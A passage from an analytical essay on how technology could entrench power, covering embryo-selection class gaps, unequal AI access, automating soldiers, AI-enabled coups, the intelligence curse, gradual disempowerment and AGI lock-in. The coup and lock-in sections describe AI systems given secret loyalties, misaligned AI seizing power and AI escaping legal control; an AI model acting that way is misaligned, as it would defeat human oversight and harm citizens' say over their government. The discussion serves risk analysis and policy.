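### A model of the inherited gap

Even a small purchase might matter if its effects accumulate. Let *D* be the average gap, in IQ points, that enhancement has created between the children of a rich class and everyone else. The next generation inherits a share *λ* of the gap, and rich parents then buy a further advantage *s*. The new gap is

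*D*′ = *λD* + *s*.

If *λ* is below 1, the gap stops growing when the part that disappears each generation equals the part that parents buy. It settles at

*D*\* = *s*/(1 − *λ*).

The table uses an invented value of 5 points for *s*.

| Share inherited (*λ*) | Gap after one generation | After three | After ten | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 50 |
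| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 | None: grows without limit |

Suppose enhancement is the only difference between rich children and other children, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in both groups. Without enhancement, a child born outside the rich class has a 50% chance of scoring above the rich children's average. A gap of 12.5 points reduces this to about 20%, and a gap of 50 points to less than one in 2,000. A society with the smaller gap would still have a lot of movement between classes, but one with the larger gap would have almost none if position depended on IQ.

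The largest gaps take a long time to develop. After three generations, or roughly 90 years, the gap is between about 10 and 15 points for all three values of *λ*. Whether the gap levels off or keeps growing makes a large difference only later, and it is unlikely that the technology, the economy or the class system would stay the same for that long.

A value of 5 for *s* is also far higher than anything happening now. It would require nearly all rich couples to use selection, nobody else to use it, and gains as large as Nucleus claims for five embryos. If a tenth of rich couples gained 3 points each, *s* would be 0.3, and the gap would settle at 3 points even if *λ* were 0.9.

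### Marriage, money and the share inherited

Marriage patterns have a strong effect on *λ*. Suppose that a share *m* of rich children have two rich parents and the rest have one, and that the rest of society is large enough for its average to stay about the same. Children with two enhanced parents inherit the whole gap on average, while those with one inherit half of it. If they all remain in the rich class,

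*λ* = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 + *m*)/2.

A *λ* of 0.6 therefore means that 20% of rich children have two rich parents, and a *λ* of 0.9 means that 80% do. If the rich married only one another, *λ* would be 1 and the gap would keep growing. The more the rich marry one another, the more a modest advantage they buy could become a lasting division, because less of it spreads to the rest of the population. Like marriage between classes, movement between them for reasons unrelated to ability, such as luck in business, would lower *λ*.

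The genetics may be less favourable to the rich than this calculation assumes. The Infinitesimal describes a study of UK Biobank data in which the direct genetic effects on a child's cognitive ability were negatively correlated (−0.588) with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. If this correlation is real, selected children might later provide slightly worse conditions for their own children's test results, and part of the gain would disappear. Hidden errors in the data are a likelier explanation, according to The Infinitesimal, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a bought gain passes fully to the next generation.

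Wealth could have the opposite effect if a larger gap lets rich parents buy more enhancement. Suppose they can buy *k* extra points for each point of the existing gap. The equation becomes *D*′ = (*λ* + *k*)*D* + *s*, and the gap grows without limit once *λ* + *k* reaches 1. If *λ* is 0.9, *k* needs to be only 0.1. Even that is difficult with present technology, because extra money mostly buys more embryos, and each additional embryo soon adds little.

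The value of the ability parents pay for also depends on the society. In a cost-benefit calculation based on 2016 scores, Branwen found that embryo selection lost $358 on average under the lowest estimate of what an IQ point is worth, and gained $6,230 under the highest. Rich parents can already help a child more than that by paying for a house near a good school.

Genes may matter more as other barriers to education fall. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compared people born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. The share with university degrees rose from about 9% to 31% across these groups, and genetic scores became better at predicting how long people stayed in education. A country that opened its universities to talented poor children could therefore make enhancement more valuable to rich children. But this is only a correlation, and none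 of these people had been selected as embryos.

### Falling prices and public provision

New technologies often start as luxuries and later become cheap. If everyone gained equal access to embryo selection after one generation, *s* would fall to zero. The gap would then halve in about 1.4 generations if *λ* were 0.6, but in 6.6 generations, or nearly 200 years, if *λ* were 0.9. In a society where the rich marry one another, the gap could therefore last long after access became equal.

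A public health service could shorten this period. If it gave everyone else 4 of the 5 points that rich parents buy, *s* would be 1, and the gap would settle at 2.5 or 10 points instead of 12.5 or 50. It could reverse the gap by offering more to poorer families, if those families wanted the treatment.

Cheap DNA tests alone wouldn't achieve this. Branwen put the cost of testing each embryo at about $200 in 2016 and expected it to fall quickly. But collecting eggs still requires drugs, doctors and a procedure that many women would rather avoid.

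Iterated embryo selection is a stronger technology in which scientists would choose high-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle might take six months or less, compared with decades for a human generation. The gain could reach several standard deviations, according to the overview *Iterated embryo selection*. One cohort of such children could be further ahead than the model above predicts after centuries of ordinary embryo selection.

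Nobody can do this in humans yet, mainly because making reliable eggs and sperm from stem cells is difficult. Branwen guessed that it was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the fixed cost could be shared among many children, but those children would be less closely related to the parents raising them. They expected selection without the technology to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

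### AI as the enhancer

A strong AI model can help someone write, program or plan today, whereas the benefits of embryo selection arrive only as a child grows up. Richer people can pay for better AI help. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month version of ChatGPT, which cost ten times as much as the ordinary paid plan. The free version had tighter limits.

Money doesn't always buy access to strong AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model, would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI restricted these abilities for security, but selective access can still help already powerful organisations.

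Workplace studies suggest that AI can narrow gaps in performance between workers. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. In an experiment with professional writing tasks, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) also found that ChatGPT reduced the gap between stronger and weaker writers.

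AI doesn't always help weaker workers. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no clear average effect on performance. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. A support agent can often use a suggested reply unchanged, but a business owner has to judge which advice suits the business.

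These results are also hard to apply to class because the people given AI in each study had the same kind of tool, so the studies don't test what happens when the rich have a better one. Suppose two people produce work worth 50 and 80 points, and an AI model produces work worth 70. If both can use the model and each submits the better of their own work and the model's, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10. If the stronger worker can also buy a model that produces work worth 110, the gap grows to 40.

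AI access also differs from a genetic advantage in that children can't inherit it biologically. A family has to keep paying for it, and loses its lead if cheap models catch up. But even a short lead can have lasting effects if someone uses it to win a university place or start a company before competitors have the same tool.

Better AI could also make embryo selection less valuable. A child conceived in 2026 won't start work until the 2040s. If machines can do most intellectual work by then, a few extra IQ points may raise earnings very little, and inherited money could matter much more than inherited ability.

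Brain implants are much further from becoming a class advantage. Companies such as Neuralink have implanted devices in small numbers of patients, mainly so that people with paralysis can control computers. These devices can restore abilities lost to illness or injury, but no implant has been shown to make a healthy person more intelligent. A healthy buyer would also have to undergo brain surgery for help that a phone can often provide.

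### The case for and against enhancement

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have a moral obligation to select the best children they can. If parents may hire a tutor to help a child think better, it isn't obvious why they should leave the same ability to chance before birth. Embryo selection also lets parents choose among embryos they could have had anyway, without changing any genes.

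Other people could benefit too. In a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom imagines raising the mental performance of ten million scientists by 1%. Nobody would notice the change in one scientist, but the combined gain could be worth as much as 100,000 additional scientists. This is a strong argument for safe, widely available enhancement, but a weaker one for a service that only a few rich families use.

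Some of the benefits parents want for their children put other children at a disadvantage. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, spoke of offering parents a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". MIT has a limited number of places, so if every applicant gained the same ability, none would have a better chance than before. Parents might still feel pressure to select embryos. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) criticises companies such as Herasight for putting this pressure on parents.

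Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) object to embryo selection even if everyone can afford it. Their report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, argues that it erodes unconditional love, stigmatises disability and narrows genetic diversity. A parent who has paid for a clever child may find it harder to accept an ordinary one, and outcomes vary so widely that disappointment is likely. Many parents who choose an embryo would still love the child whatever happened, so the objection is stronger as a worry about what people will come to expect of children than as a prediction about every family.

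Americans seem to distinguish between screening embryos to prevent illness and screening them to choose traits. In a survey reported by Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, nearly three-quarters supported screening for health risks, but only about a third approved of it for traits unrelated to disease.

A ban on selecting for intelligence would respect that distinction, but it could also increase inequality if rich couples went abroad for treatment. Public provision would reduce the inequality but encourage more parents to choose their children by predicted IQ. The gains are now so small and uncertain that either a ban or a subsidy would probably do little to keep classes open. The choice would matter much more if iterated selection began to work. A government that waited until then might already face a generation of enhanced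 children whose parents had strong reasons to oppose sharing the technology.

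## Replacing the people a regime depends on

The mechanisms described so far still need people to carry them out. Even Xinjiang's policing platform relied on officials to check the people it flagged, and some officials faked the checks. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler would no longer need those people's cooperation. No state is close to replacing all of them, so the case for this mechanism depends mostly on history, analogy and argument. It still deserves attention because the people who bring down dictators are usually people the dictators relied on.

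### Why rulers have needed other people

The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. A ruler therefore has to hold together a ruling coalition, the people whose active support he needs to stay in power. This coalition typically includes generals, security chiefs and senior officials.

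The coalition in turn depends on many more people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government that wants skilled workers has to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army may have to extend political rights. The paper argues that such investments helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

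Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, so it risks a coup if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Individual officers can also refuse orders.

Soldiers who refused orders helped to end the Russian monarchy. In March 1917, strikes and protests over bread filled the streets of Petrograd, then the capital, and Tsar Nicholas II ordered the city's commander to stop them. On 11 March, soldiers, including some from the Volynsky Regiment, fired on the crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning, the Volynsky soldiers refused to go out again and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. By evening, tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolt. The army's senior generals advised Nicholas to abdicate, and he did on 15 March.

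The Volynsky soldiers obeyed on Sunday and mutinied on Monday, so even their officers couldn't reliably predict what they would do. A ruler who knows that soldiers might refuse an order has a reason not to give it. But a refusal changes little if enough other people obey. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him, and in June the army cleared the streets by force.

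### How many people must obey?

Suppose, as an illustration, that an order succeeds if 60% of the force complies. Let *a* be the share of the force that is automated and always obedient, and *h* the share of the remaining humans who comply. The order succeeds if

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h* ≥ 0.6,

so the government needs

*h* ≥ (0.6 − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

If half the force is automated, the machines supply 50 of the 60 percentage points needed. The humans, who are the other half, have to supply only 10, so 20% of them must comply. At 60% automation, no humans need to comply.

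To connect this to the exit rate, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regime faces a crisis requiring such an order in 10% of years and falls if the order fails. The share of humans who will comply is unpredictable, with every level from 0% to 100% equally likely. The chance that the order fails then equals the share who must comply for it to succeed. Other causes of collapse add 2 percentage points to the annual exit rate.

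| Automated share of the force | Humans who must comply | Exit rate per year | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 8% | 12.5 years |
| 20% | 50% | 7% | 14 years |
| 40% | 33% | 5.3% | 19 years |
| 50% | 20% | 4% | 25 years |
| 60% | 0% | 2% | 50 years |

The first 20 points of automation add less than two years to the regime's expected life, while the last 10 add 25 years. A country could therefore automate much of its army with little visible effect on its politics, then suddenly lose an important check on its rulers.

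The example treats the force as a single pool, but real forces depend on people with different jobs. Suppose machines replace every soldier but only a tenth of the technicians who repair the machines, and an order needs 60% compliance in each group. About 56% of the human technicians must still comply. The example also treats refusal as staying in barracks, but the soldiers in Petrograd joined the other side and took their rifles with them.

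It also assumes that the machines obey the government. Above 40% automation, an order can't succeed without the machines, because even if every human obeys, they make up less than the required 60% of the force. Above 60% automation, the government's control of the force depends entirely on whom the machines obey.

### AI-enabled coups

Whoever controls those machines might be able to seize power with very little help. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a tiny group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. Or a few executives or officials could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing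 weapons.

AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) opens with ordinary coups, which are harder to keep secret than AI-enabled ones because plotters have to recruit officers, any of whom may report them. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit independently has a 10% chance of reporting the plot. A plot that needs 20 recruits then has only a 12% chance of staying secret, compared with 81% for one that needs two. Replacing people with AI could therefore matter even if the AI were no better at planning a coup than a competent colonel.

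This argument is mainly about how a society enters dictatorship. Once a dictator is in power, the same technology could make him safer or less safe. He would have fewer generals to fear, but the engineers who maintain the machines might gain the generals' former power, and a plot against him would need fewer people.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules on what AI systems may help people do, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the supply of advanced chips across democratic countries. These measures could protect a democracy, but a dictator could adopt some of them too. Many dictators already divide their armed forces into rival units so that no single commander can overthrow them.

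The argument also assumes that the AI does what the plotter wants. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its users didn't intend, to take power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to control it. The reader adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotter, this would suggest alignment was working.

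So a lasting human dictatorship of this kind requires AI that is capable enough to take over a country and obedient enough to hand control to the plotter. Needing both makes the outcome less likely, but it might not deter an attempt, since the plotter could wrongly believe that the AI was loyal.

### The intelligence curse

A regime also needs money, and in oil states little of it comes from the work of ordinary people. According to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can affect who holds power by voting or rebelling. The financial reason is weak in a rentier state, which relies mainly on income from a resource such as oil, because better schools don't bring more oil out of the ground. If AI did most of the work, a government could rely on taxes from AI companies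 and would have just as little financial reason to educate anyone.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. An oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and it may develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and it won't run out.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on taxing AI companies as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

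A simple calculation shows how the financial and political reasons work together. Let *x* be yearly public spending per citizen. Suppose it brings in *T*√*x* in taxes and is worth another *R*√*x* to the rulers because it makes them less likely to lose power. The square root means that each extra pound achieves less than the one before. The rulers want (*T* + *R*)√*x* − *x* to be as large as possible, so they spend

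*x* = (*T* + *R*)²/4.

| Situation (invented numbers) | *T* | *R* | Spending per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's work is valuable | 200 | 100 | £22,500 |
| Their work loses half its value to the state | 100 | 100 | £10,000 |
| Their work is worthless, but they can still threaten the rulers | 0 | 100 | £2,500 |
| Their work is worthless, but they are twice as threatening | 0 | 200 | £10,000 |
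| They have neither economic nor political power | 0 | 0 | £0 |

A regime's spending on its people reaches zero only when they lose their political power as well as their economic value. Oil states differ greatly in how much they spend on their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources from 1995 to 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period.

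Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that a credible threat of revolt can push autocrats to build welfare states. Oman's rulers faced a high *R* in the calculation. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because surveillance could reveal nearly every serious threat and drones could defeat an armed uprising. A ruler who had granted welfare out of fear could then take it away.

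The comparison also shows that a ruler can last without treating people badly. Each country had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s, but one had expanding public services while the other had little functioning government outside the security services. Income that doesn't depend on citizens may help a ruler stay in power, but these two cases don't show that it makes a society bad.

Democracies can do even better with resource wealth. Norway already had a well-run democracy when it discovered oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada also stayed democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialise. Oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may harm democracy only in certain places or periods, such as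 after the price rises of the 1970s. The economist Paul Krugman calls the wider claim that resources hold economies back "familiar though controversial".

The experience of oil-rich countries is therefore weak evidence that AI wealth would ruin every country. It better supports the narrower claim that such wealth is most dangerous where citizens have little political power when it arrives. Drago and Laine largely accept this, since they think democracy is probably necessary to escape the resource curse.

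One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* thinks the worry is misplaced, because AI able to automate the entire economy would already be too dangerous to control. This objection is strongest against predictions of full automation. But a government could lose much of its reason to invest in people well before then, as the second row of the table shows.

### Would the rich still need a state?

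In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) takes a bleaker view, comparing the people who own the machines with feudal lords. Lords were violent and far richer than their peasants, but they couldn't grow their own food. They therefore protected peasants in return for labour, and lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who ran their estates. A family with enough robots would need none of these people.

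A rich class might not need customers either. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and spends the profits on food, cooks and cleaners, and the government taxes the company, the wages and the purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots for its own house and farm, the government has no sales or wages left to tax. This conflicts with the intelligence curse, in which governments grow rich by taxing AI companies. If Carvalho is right, the lasting injustice might come from a rich class that has largely escaped the state rather than from an all-powerful government.

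Carvalho also thinks elites would have less reason to tolerate democracy. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up wealth and power partly because they feared strikes and revolution, which threatened their factories and their lives. Machines that don't strike would reduce that fear. Carvalho presents this scenario as a worst case and doesn't claim it is likely. The scenario assumes voters would do nothing while the tax system collapsed, although they could tax land or robots. To keep democratic institutions strong, Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lottery, which would give ordinary people a share of power that didn't depend on their work.

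### Disempowerment without a plotter

People could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen through many separate decisions to adopt AI. Each decision seems reasonable, and anyone who holds out falls behind. Ministries adopt AI because it is cheaper and works all night. Armies adopt it because rival armies do. Governments that value control like it because software doesn't take bribes or build its own following.

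Even if elections continued, politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones, until neither they nor the voters could judge the results. AI companies could also use their profits to influence policy, and favourable policy would bring them more profit.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the ways people deliberately steer society, such as voting and boycotts, from the influence people have because institutions need them. They think the second kind may matter more and is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't preserve this influence. A company's AI could cut costs and a tax office's AI could raise revenue, both as instructed, while people in general lost their influence over both institutions.

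In this scenario, even the rulers might end up with little control. No particular leader or party lasts, but the arrangement in which institutions no longer serve people does. This could still count as lock-in if people had lost every practical means of changing the arrangement.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting over it. "Social singularity" is Jedlička's term for an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, possibly before that AI arrives.

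This is a serious gap in the argument, since industrialisation produced unions, revolutions and welfare states. But earlier movements succeeded partly because employers and governments needed the people in them. A rough model shows why this matters. Let *a* be the share of people whose work machines have replaced. These people have a grievance, while the remaining share, 1 − *a*, can still cause trouble by stopping work. If pressure for change depends on both, it might be proportional to

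*a*(1 − *a*).

In the model, pressure rises until half the people have lost their jobs and then falls, and is no higher at 90% than at 10%. If automation takes 40 years to go from 20% to 80%, people have several decades to organise and win new laws, but if it takes four years, they may have only one election. Jedlička's objection is therefore much more convincing if automation is slow. The model leaves out votes, which people keep when they lose their jobs, and some people's willingness to protest on behalf of others.

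### Institutions that preserve their own goals

Automation could also keep a regime's goals from changing when successors want different things, which no ruler has managed to do. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, though the argument is about whether this is feasible, not how likely it is.

The first requirement is a lasting record of the goals. Later judges have to decide what a written constitution means, but an AGI that understood the founders' wishes could be stored as data and asked about situations the founders never imagined. Error correction, which computers already use to repair damaged files, could keep the data intact, and copies in many places would protect it from fires and wars.

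A mind that keeps learning might still change its goals. The institution could therefore keep an original version and restart it for important decisions, telling it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently, let them discuss the question and take a majority vote.

Voting is very effective against random errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of departing from the original goals in a given decision, independently of the others. The chance that a majority departs is then about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

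But the copies come from the same original, so they may share its faults. If there is a 0.5% chance that some situation misleads all of them at once, adding copies can't reduce the risk below 0.5%. A 0.5% error rate would be excellent for a court but far too high for an institution meant to last. A regime with a constant exit rate would need that rate to be about one in 1.4 million a year to have an even chance of surviving for a million years.

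Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious institution could keep its AI away from situations that might mislead it, even if this meant banning some philosophy or halting technological progress. The institution would also have to be strong enough to stop anyone from building a rival. They think an institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could cheaply make enough loyal AGI systems to watch everyone who might threaten it.

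They concede that nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably. If the problem remains unsolved as AI becomes more powerful, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control, rather than a return to ordinary politics. They also allow that thoughtful institutions that start with different values might eventually converge on similar ones. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could preserve the full range of goals.

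AI might make an autocrat less secure long before it could replace the people he depends on. The legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is beginning to escape legal and political control, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to this as democracies. Part of the reason is that a dictator can keep a general loyal with promotions or the threat of prison, but threats of punishment don't work on an AI agent.

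Veitch probably overstates how far AI is outside the law, since courts can still punish the people and companies that use it. A dictator can also test, copy and reset software, which he can't do with a general. Replacing people makes him safer only if these tests ensure obedience more reliably than fear and rewards did.

### What governments have automated so far

Governments currently use AI mostly to help soldiers and officials, not to replace them. In Ukraine, drones attack targets and ground robots carry supplies and wounded soldiers, but people still launch, repair and mostly steer them. In December 2025 the US defence department began offering commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff through a service called GenAI.mil. American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

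None of this comes close to an army that can act without people, but AI that only makes people more productive could still strengthen a ruler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs 60,000 of its 100,000 officers to obey an order, and the order fails because only 50,000 would. If AI lets 20,000 officers do the same work, the government can keep the 20,000 it trusts most and dismiss the rest. It would then need far fewer loyal officers, but it would still have to identify them. Officers who fear for their jobs have good reason to fake loyalty, which is also a problem for other attempts to learn what frightened people think. Closely monitoring those who remain might help expose the pretence.

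### Can a supplier refuse?

If machines replace soldiers, the companies that supply the machines might be able to refuse orders in the soldiers' place. A dispute in early 2026 between the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, partly tested this.

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the department. The company accepted most military uses of Claude but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, partly because he thought current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department said that it had no plans for either use, but that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces could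 carry out.

President Donald Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but said the agreement also excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

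The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse a government, that it can suffer for refusing, and that the government can quickly turn to a competitor. The soldiers in Petrograd were much harder to replace, because they refused during a crisis and the Tsar had no other reliable army nearby. Anthropic refused in advance and in public, which gave the department time to find alternatives. But the department allowed itself up to six months to phase out Claude, so a supplier that withdrew during a crisis might have more power than one that argued over a contract.

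The earlier threshold example suggests how much several independent suppliers could matter. Suppose that 60% of a force is automated, and that three companies each supply a third of the machines and can disable their own. If all three cooperate, the government needs no human support. If one refuses, the machines that still work make up only 40% of the force, so half of the human soldiers must comply. If two refuse, all of the human soldiers must comply.

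That protection disappears if the government can force the company to cooperate or run the machines without its help. The same power is also a problem in democracies, where a supplier could use it to block an elected government's legitimate orders. Anthropic could challenge its treatment in court, which a company in a dictatorship might not be able to do. If a ruler trained the models in a state laboratory, there would be no outside supplier, and only the engineers who worked there could refuse.

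## How the mechanisms differ and combine

Governments tend to adopt these tools together. Xinjiang's police had cameras, flagging software and checkpoints at the same time, in a country that also censors the internet. To work out what such a combination does, it helps to ask which ways of ending a regime or social order each mechanism makes less likely. The table's final column rates the evidence that a mechanism makes a society last, which is usually weaker than the evidence that the technology works.

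| Mechanism | Who acts | What changes | Exit it may close | Feedback | Speed | Main limit | Evidence for entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | Police and software suppliers | Protesters lose anonymity | Revolt | Damps when unrest drives purchases, but other buyers can keep the technology improving | Months to years | Little protection against coups | Moderate for smaller surges of local unrest, weak for regime survival |
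| Predictive policing | Police and local officials | The state acts before people organise | Revolt | Fear deters organising, but wrongful detentions create opponents | Weeks, once staff and camps exist | False alarms and the labour of checking them | Weak, despite strong evidence of mass detention |
| Automated censorship | Platforms under government orders | People see less of one another's dissent | Revolt | Damps, because self-censorship spoils the training data | Seconds per post | Poor performance in crises | Weak, mostly from simulation |
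| Automated propaganda | Governments and chatbot suppliers | Opinions | Revolt or election defeat | Fades without repetition, but could amplify if models learn from users | Minutes to persuade, months to fade | Rival messages | Weak, despite strong evidence of short-term persuasion |
| Algorithmic management | Employers | Workers' bargaining power | Reform of labour law | Could amplify through weaker unions and laws | Years | Rival employers and regulation | Weak beyond some evidence on pay |
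| Cognitive enhancement | Rich families and clinics | Who has the most valuable abilities | Movement between classes | Levels off unless wealth or marriage within the class preserves the gap | Generations | Small gains and low uptake | Very weak |
| Replacing people | Rulers and AI suppliers | Whose obedience a ruler needs | Defection, perhaps succession | Small effect below a threshold, large effect near it | Possibly slow, then sudden | Unreliable machines and the people who control them | Very weak, from history and argument |

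Surveillance, prediction, censorship and propaganda protect a regime mainly against popular revolt. Only replacing people with AI does much to protect it against insiders, who have removed far more dictators than crowds have.

Algorithmic management and cognitive enhancement entrench relations between employers and workers or between classes, which could outlast several governments. Because neither mechanism directly protects a regime, a combined model of regime survival has to leave them out. They would need their own exit rates, such as the yearly chance that new laws restore workers' bargaining power.

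### Adding exit rates

Take a dictatorship that can end in four ways. The people may revolt, its soldiers and officials may abandon it, a leader's death may bring in someone who dismantles it, or a foreign army may defeat it. Call the yearly chances *r*, *d*, *s* and *f*. If they are small and unrelated, the total exit rate is close to their sum, and the expected duration is

*E* = 1/(*r* + *d* + *s* + *f*).

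The table uses invented numbers.

| Situation | Revolt | Defection | Succession | Foreign defeat | Total exit rate | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 6% | 17 years |
| Risk of revolt halves | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 20 years |
| No revolt | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 25 years |
| No revolt or defection | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 50 years |
| No domestic exits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100 years |

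Even software that prevented every revolt would add only about eight years to the regime's expected duration, because the other exits still total 4% a year. If the exits that a tool leaves open total *h*, the tool can't raise the expected duration above 1/*h*. Several tools aimed at the same exit soon approach this ceiling. If surveillance, prediction, censorship and propaganda each independently halved the risk of revolt, the risk would fall from 2% to 0.125% a year, and the regime would be expected to last about 24 years.

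The years a tool adds also depend on which other threats the regime has already dealt with. Preventing revolt adds eight years to a regime's expected duration in the baseline case. If the regime has already dealt with defection and succession, preventing revolt adds 67 years, raising the expected duration from 33 years to 100. The effect of surveillance therefore varies between regimes, and a tool that adds few years to today's dictatorships could add many to one with an automated army.

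The 6% total is invented but realistic. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, with a median duration of 14 years. A constant exit rate of just under 5% a year would produce that median. The exit rate was about 2% a year for monarchies and 13% for military regimes.

Such figures depend on what counts as the end of a regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) splits the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years in both datasets, it counts 925 regimes, compared with 487 in Geddes and colleagues' data. *Cliophysics* (2010), using a widely used set of democracy scores, gives autocracies a mean duration of only 10.65 years.

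The rate for defection is harder to check. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) records successful coups in 376 of 10,764 country-years, or 3.5%, but a coup can replace a dictator without ending the dictatorship.

The model also has no exit for regimes that are transformed by their own rulers. Djuve and colleagues examined more than 1,900 regimes since 1789 and found that the most common endings were coups and transformations guided by the people in power. A leader's natural death was the rarest. With the model's three domestic exits closed, a regime would be expected to last 100 years. If rulers also chose to transform their own regime in 1% of years, that would fall to 50. Surveillance can't close this exit, because nobody is forcing the ruler out, but machines that kept pursuing a founder's goals might close it.

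### What follows an exit

According to Geddes and colleagues, more than half of autocratic breakdowns led to another dictatorship. If exactly half did, and each new autocracy had the same 6% exit rate, a country's expected time under autocratic rule would be 33 years rather than 17. The new rulers might also inherit the old regime's cameras and files.

How an autocratic regime falls seems to affect whether democracy follows. Fewer than one in five breakdowns caused by coups, uprisings, insurgents or invasion led to democracy, compared with almost three-quarters of those that came through elections or rule changes made by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that they didn't control for other differences between these countries. But if the pattern is causal, a tool that prevents peaceful transitions could prolong autocratic rule in a country without making any particular regime last longer.

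### When causes overlap

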